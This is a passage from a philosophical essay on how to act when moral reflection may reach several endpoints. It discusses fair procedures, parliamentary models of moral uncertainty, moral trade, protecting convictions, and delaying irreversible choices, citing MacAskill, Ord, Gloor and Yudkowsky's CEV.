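If all reasonable procedures would reject a world full of torture, the choice between them doesn't affect whether people create such a world on purpose. But people could also avoid it by fixing a decent outcome now, so avoiding it is not by itself a reason to use a procedure instead. A procedure has an advantage only if some terrible outcomes don't yet look terrible. For example, a world that ran on the labour of suffering digital minds might seem acceptable to people who believed the minds felt nothing, and further reflection could reveal the mistake.

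Lukas Gloor is less reassured by what careful people would decide. In an article that MichaelA quotes, he argues that most future suffering would probably come from compassionate people losing control of events, not from anything they chose after years of reflection. If so, arrangements that keep a procedure working may do more to prevent disaster than the choice between reasonable procedures. But according to *Long reflection*, humanity constantly has to trade safety from catastrophe against keeping its moral options open.

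### Fair procedures

Another defence of procedures is that a result can be fair because of how people reached it. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called this *pure procedural justice*. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is, because there is no independent standard for who ought to have won. A criminal trial does have an independent standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict.

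An antirealist could compare reflection about values to the bets, while a realist would compare it to the trial. But two games can both be fair and still favour different players. Someone who is good at poker would rather play poker than roulette. Similarly, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority can both be fair voting rules, but they give different results when 60 per cent of people support a proposal.

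Fairness is still a reason to prefer procedures to fixed outcomes. People who lose a fair vote had a chance to persuade the others, unlike people who live under a decree. That chance matters even if the voting rule affected the result, provided the losers also had a say in choosing the rule. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislators without anyone's consent. A small group that designed a long reflection for everyone else would be open to the same complaint, however neutral the design was.

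People who make a bet risk their own money, but a long reflection would also decide the fate of animals and people not yet born, who can't consent to it. A fair vote among living adults would not make it right to torture either group. Fairness can therefore justify a procedure to its participants without showing that the values it produces are good. MacAskill sets aside whether a truly great future must come about through a just or legitimate process, but anyone who thinks it must has a further reason to prefer some procedures to others.

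### Correcting mistakes

The best reason to secure a procedure rather than an outcome is that a procedure can respond to new information. Suppose people permanently allow insect farming because they believe insects feel nothing, and then discover that insects suffer. The farms stay open if the outcome is fixed, but people have a chance to close them under almost any procedure that lets them discuss the evidence. This advantage doesn't depend on moral realism, because the mistake was about what insects feel, and people can recognize it by their own values.

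Mistakes about values are harder to correct, because people following a procedure can detect only what its standards count as a mistake. If the procedure gives no weight to animals, they may learn more and more about insects without ever concluding that insect suffering matters. They would have to change the procedure to correct that.

The US Constitution shows how difficult it can be for a procedure to correct a mistake that its original rules protected. The Constitution included a way to amend itself, but until 1808 it barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. The amendment procedure did help to end slavery, but only in 1865, after a civil war.

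A procedure that people can easily change has the opposite problem, because they might use it to end open discussion. If the chance of that were 1 per cent per century, and nobody could restore open discussion once it ended, the chance that it would last 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. This is a good reason for Forethought to want structures that people can't easily overturn, but that would also preserve any faults in them. Ord considers locking in only the rule that nothing else should be locked in, and thinks delays or large supermajorities would probably work better. These would make rash changes less likely, but would also let a minority block good ones.

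Correction may also need outside pressure. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* worries that people may have learned to deliberate well only because they had to compete. Current methods of reasoning owe much to the European Enlightenment and spread partly by conquest and partly because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. A single procedure for all of humanity would end such violent competition, but it would also leave people with no other society to compare themselves with, so they might not notice if their reasoning slowly got worse.

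### Ranking procedures by reliability

A moral realist can reject the claim that there is no reason to prefer one procedure over another. If X is the moral truth, a procedure that reaches it 90 per cent of the time is better than one that reaches it 20 per cent. Choosing the more reliable procedure does not impose X on people, just as choosing an accurate thermometer does not set the temperature of a room.

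It is hard to find out which procedure is reliable. One could test procedures on questions people are confident they can answer, and reject any that led to the conclusion that slavery is acceptable. But two procedures might pass every such test and still give different answers about digital minds. The tests also depend on what the people who set them are confident about. In Aristotle's Athens, many people would have rejected a procedure because it led to the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

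Realists could look for agreement between procedures that work in very different ways. If most of them led to the same conclusion, that would be some evidence for it, unless they shared a bias. But when procedures agreed, the choice between them would matter little. A procedure's reliability would matter most where reasonable procedures disagreed, which is also where it would be hardest to judge. MacAskill said in an early interview that if very well-informed people failed to converge after a vast amount of reflection, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

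### A difference of degree

The argument against procedures is therefore too strong, but choosing a procedure does give someone power over the resulting values. How much power depends partly on the people who use the procedure, because its result, unlike an outcome fixed in advance, usually depends on what they come to think.

Suppose a long reflection will end with a vote on whether to ban animal farming, and its designers must choose between requiring a simple majority and requiring two thirds. If 80 per cent of people end up supporting a ban, it passes under either rule, and if 30 per cent do, it fails under either. The designers' choice affects the result only if support ends up between a half and two thirds, whereas someone who fixed the outcome in advance would decide the question at any level of support.

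The power this gives the designers depends on where support is likely to end up. If every level from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the choice of rule matters about one time in six. If support is certain to end up between 55 and 65 per cent, the choice of rule decides the outcome, and designers with a reliable forecast can choose that outcome on purpose. Their power would last longest if the first result were irreversible, for instance because the farmed species had gone extinct. If people could vote again every generation, a later change of opinion could overturn the result.

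## Ways to act when reflection has several endpoints

Even if Giovanni knew that careful reflection could lead him to several sets of values, he would still have to decide what to do about the suit. Philosophers and writers on the long-term future have suggested ways to make such decisions without first settling which endpoint is right. All of these methods still require a choice of procedure, but that choice matters more in some than in others.

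### Acting on what the runs share

One suggestion is to run reflection many times, varying the reading order, the companions and the method, and to act only on conclusions that every run reaches. Suppose an AI simulates five versions of Giovanni's reflection. He reads Peter Singer early in runs 1 and 2, and late in runs 3 and 4. In run 5, his only companions think that people owe strangers nothing except help in an emergency.

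| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must he rescue the drowning child? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it wrong to hurt animals for fun? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must he give anything to distant children? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must he donate the price of the suit? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The runs settle the first two questions but not the other two, which include the one about the suit. But the number of settled questions depends on which runs he counts. If he discards run 5 because his companions influenced him too much, the runs settle three questions. If he had asked only for runs 1 and 2, they would settle all four. If he adds a sixth run, in which he ends up caring only about beings that can reason, only the first question remains settled.

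Adding runs doesn't help someone who insists on unanimity. If each run has an independent 2 per cent chance of rejecting some conclusion, five runs will all accept it about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred runs will do so only about 13 per cent of the time. Someone who can do billions of runs therefore has to choose how much dissent to ignore.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted whether an AI acts on an uncertain result of reflection to depend on the action. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

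An AI doesn't need to settle every disagreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might object to being turned into paperclips but never agree on the best pizza toppings. An AI could prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's advice that when reflection has several stable endpoints, an AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between the endpoints itself.

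Giovanni can't keep his options open so easily. If he leaves the money in the bank while he waits for his runs to converge, the distant child gets no more help than if he had bought the suit. He needs a default for unsettled questions, and any default will favor some of his possible selves over others.

### Giving each endpoint a vote

He could also let his possible selves vote. This approach is modeled on work about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) introduced a *parliamentary model*, from work with Toby Ord, in which moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it was under-determined.

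Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some of the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament never adopts something that almost everyone rejects. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they don't.

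In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts the welfare of all animals, and 20 per cent to a ban on eating pork. Three reasonable rules lead to different choices. If she follows her most probable theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which theories with a combined probability of 50 per cent allow. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because none of the delegates would strongly object to it.

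On LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author apply the model to one person's possible selves. An AI would extrapolate the person from different starting times and along different paths, then seat some of the resulting selves in a parliament where they could vote and trade. The members need to be chosen carefully, because if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, filling the seats at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". They defend the model as a way for an AI to estimate what a person values, so it doesn't have to be perfect. But if there is no further fact about which endpoint is really hers, the parliament has nothing to estimate.

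An antirealist would also need another way to allocate seats, since he can't use the probability that each endpoint is true. He might use the share of runs that reach each endpoint. In the table above, the selves who would donate the price of the suit have two of the five seats. If the AI had simulated four early readings of Singer instead of two, and all four had ended the same way, those selves would have a majority, with four of the seven seats.

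The parliament's decisions depend as much on its rules as on its membership. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) studies the model using bargaining theory, which has to settle cases like the following. Suppose two delegates score three policies. Policy A is worth 10 to the first delegate and 1 to the second, B is worth 1 and 10, and C is worth 4 to each.

- If they add up the scores, A and B tie at 11, and C loses with 8.
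- Under a rule due to the mathematician John Nash, they multiply their gains over what each would get without a deal. If both would get 0, C wins with 16, against 10 for A and B.
- If the first delegate would get 3 without a deal, A wins with 7 × 1 = 7, against 1 × 4 = 4 for C. The first delegate would refuse B.

Even the order in which the parliament votes can decide the result. Newberry and Ord describe three equally large groups of delegates. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament chooses between two options and then between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option always wins. Giovanni could therefore set up a parliament to deal with path dependence and find that its decisions depend on the order of the votes. A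 single vote covering every choice he will ever face would remove some of these problems, but Newberry and Ord think it would be too complicated to offer much guidance. They concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### Trading instead of agreeing

People who have reached different endpoints may not need to make one decision together. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives an example of a trade between Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the trade makes the world better. Trade can help even direct opponents. Two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns on gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

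In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the distant future. Suppose most people want a good version of ordinary life and a small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, has a similar example in which environmentalists get the Earth and utilitarians get distant galaxies.

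Moorhouse and MacAskill set several conditions for such a deal to produce a nearly ideal future. Some people with power must hold the right values and want to act on them, though one in a million might be enough. Power must therefore be spread widely enough to include some of these people. People must be able to rely on one another's promises, which advanced AI could make easier by enforcing contracts. A majority must not be able to ban what a minority values most.

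The groups also need to want different things, or things they can produce together. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create a society with plenty of both. But if two groups each want every extra galaxy as much as the last one, and have incompatible plans for it, one can gain only if the other loses. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar values can therefore have less to trade. For example, two people who worship different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

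A bargain between endpoints is harder when one person could reach both by different routes. Two versions of Giovanni, for example, might both become utilitarians but disagree about which experience is best. They would then want the same resources for different purposes.

Trade also depends on what people have before they start. Ord notes that nobody would freely accept a deal they considered worse than no deal, so the starting position limits what they can agree on. Giovanni's hypothetical selves own nothing until someone gives them a budget, and setting those budgets amounts to deciding how much each self counts. Timing also matters, because people who bargained today might settle for health and wealth and let others have the galaxies, but people who were already enormously rich might want the galaxies for themselves.

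Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he may well think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Even rare threats could be disastrous on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit of harm counted as much as 100 units of good, the harm would outweigh all the good done with the other 99 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied threats in depth, and they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

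MacAskill still considers trade the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. He once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise the estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Protecting firm convictions

An individual might instead reflect only in ways that leave their firmest convictions unchanged. Lukas Gloor defended this option in reply to an argument for betting on convergence. According to that argument, if all good procedures lead to the same values, people who trust their present convictions too much will miss out. If the procedures lead to different values, the outcomes have equal standing and nobody loses anything by deferring to one of them, so everyone should defer in either case.

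Gloor thinks this works only for people whose values are still largely undefined. Someone who already cares deeply about something could lose it by following a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary, and by his present values that is a real loss. Let *p* be the probability that procedures converge, *g* what he would gain by deferring if they do, and *l* what he would lose if they don't, all measured by his present values. Deferring is then worthwhile if

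p × g > (1 − p) × l

The argument for deferring assumes that *l* is zero. If *p* is 0.3 and *g* is 10, he should defer when *l* is 2, because *pg* is 3 and (1 − *p*)*l* is only 1.4. He should not defer when *l* is 8, because (1 − *p*)*l* is then 5.6. Gloor suggests that such a person use a conservative procedure, which fills in what he is unsure about without putting his convictions at risk.

Carlsmith replied that greater confidence seems to be a reason for conservatism, but that people who are very unsure of their values might choose it too. He thought it might be fairly reasonable for everyone. Conservatism does seem reasonable for people who distrust the available procedures more than they distrust themselves.

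*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite policy for society. People would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once these AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Gloor's argument gives people with settled values a reason to ask which of their convictions such AIs might abandon.

The problem for conservatives is that people's confidence in a conviction may itself depend on the path their reflection happened to take. If people grow attached to whichever principles they meet first, as Gloor himself has suggested, protecting their firm convictions preserves the influence of those early encounters. It also shields bad convictions from reflection along with good ones, including a slaveholder's firm belief that slavery is acceptable.

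Giving present people a veto raises the same problem. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the outcome of an extrapolation and could only approve or reject it. He compared this to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that.

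### Staying open to revision

Conservatism exempts some values from reflection. Another response leaves everything open to revision, including the procedure for reflection, and delays irreversible steps.

Since the first version of CEV was meant to be replaceable, Yudkowsky tried to leave out anything that would be hard to remove. He had proposed rules about how much agreement the AI would need before acting, but later in the same paper he decided that they mostly didn't belong in the first version, because people can hardly get rid of a rule requiring compromise if they have to compromise on how to do it. He also opposed starting with a system that carried out each individual's extrapolated wishes. Humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back, because nobody in an individual system would be able to change the rules for everyone.

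Yudkowsky accepted that different first versions might rewrite themselves into different final ones, each the best by its own standards. He didn't mind, as long as they all led to good places to live. But as he put it, "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would choose the first version, and someone has to judge what counts as a good place to live.

Delay also has disadvantages. Suppose a society has a 70 per cent chance of making the right irreversible choice now, 80 per cent after a century of reflection and 83 per cent after two. If each century of waiting destroys 5 per cent of what the choice could achieve, the expected value is 0.70 now, 0.76 after one century and about 0.75 after two, so the society should wait one century. If each century destroys 15 per cent, it should act at once, since waiting a century gives only 0.68. These figures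 are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. The example also depends on reflection making the right choice more likely. If reflection only moves people from one endpoint to another, they may gain nothing by waiting.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. A society that spent a year deciding whether this was acceptable, and carried on in the meantime, would kill about 73 billion more. It could stop farming chickens until it had decided, but that would deprive people of food they might turn out to be entitled to eat. Wrongly stopping looks much easier to put right than wrongly continuing, although people who care little about chickens may disagree about which mistake is worse.

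### If reflection converges after all

Ideally, a response would do reasonably well whether or not reflection converges.

| Response | If reflection converges | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act on what the runs share | The runs eventually settle every question | People keep their common ground, and a default decides the rest |
| Hold a parliament | The delegates agree, so the rules hardly matter | Each endpoint has some influence, depending on seats and rules |
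| Trade | Those who have converged can still bargain with people who don't want to act on the result | Groups that want different things can each get most of what they want, unless threats spoil the deal |
| Protect firm convictions | People may keep a mistake that reflection would have corrected | People keep what they care about now |
| Delay and allow revision | People reach the shared endpoint, but late | People avoid fixing one endpoint too early, but pay for waiting |

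The first two responses have little downside if reflection converges, apart from the effort of running them. Protecting convictions has the largest downside if reflection converges and may have the largest benefit if it doesn't, so the case for it depends most on how likely a person thinks convergence is. People can combine some of these responses. Giovanni could act at once where his runs agree, let a parliament divide his spare income, and exempt a few convictions from both.

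Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mainly as if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, though they take seriously the possibility that there would be almost no convergence. Suppose someone has a billionth of all power. If there is almost no convergence, she might manage to increase her power a hundredfold, which on their assumptions would raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be worth if she controlled everything. If there is broad convergence, and the future would achieve 10 per cent of its potential if humanity survived, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. They think a person who devoted her life to the problem could do better than that.

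This argument compares the value of the future in two situations in which the person might have quite different values. MacAskill gives a second reason, which he considers much more debatable. He expects that if there were almost no convergence, his values after reflection would be closer to common sense, and he would care less about what happened to distant galaxies. Someone who already has firm and ambitious plans for those galaxies would not have this reason to discount the possibility of almost no convergence.
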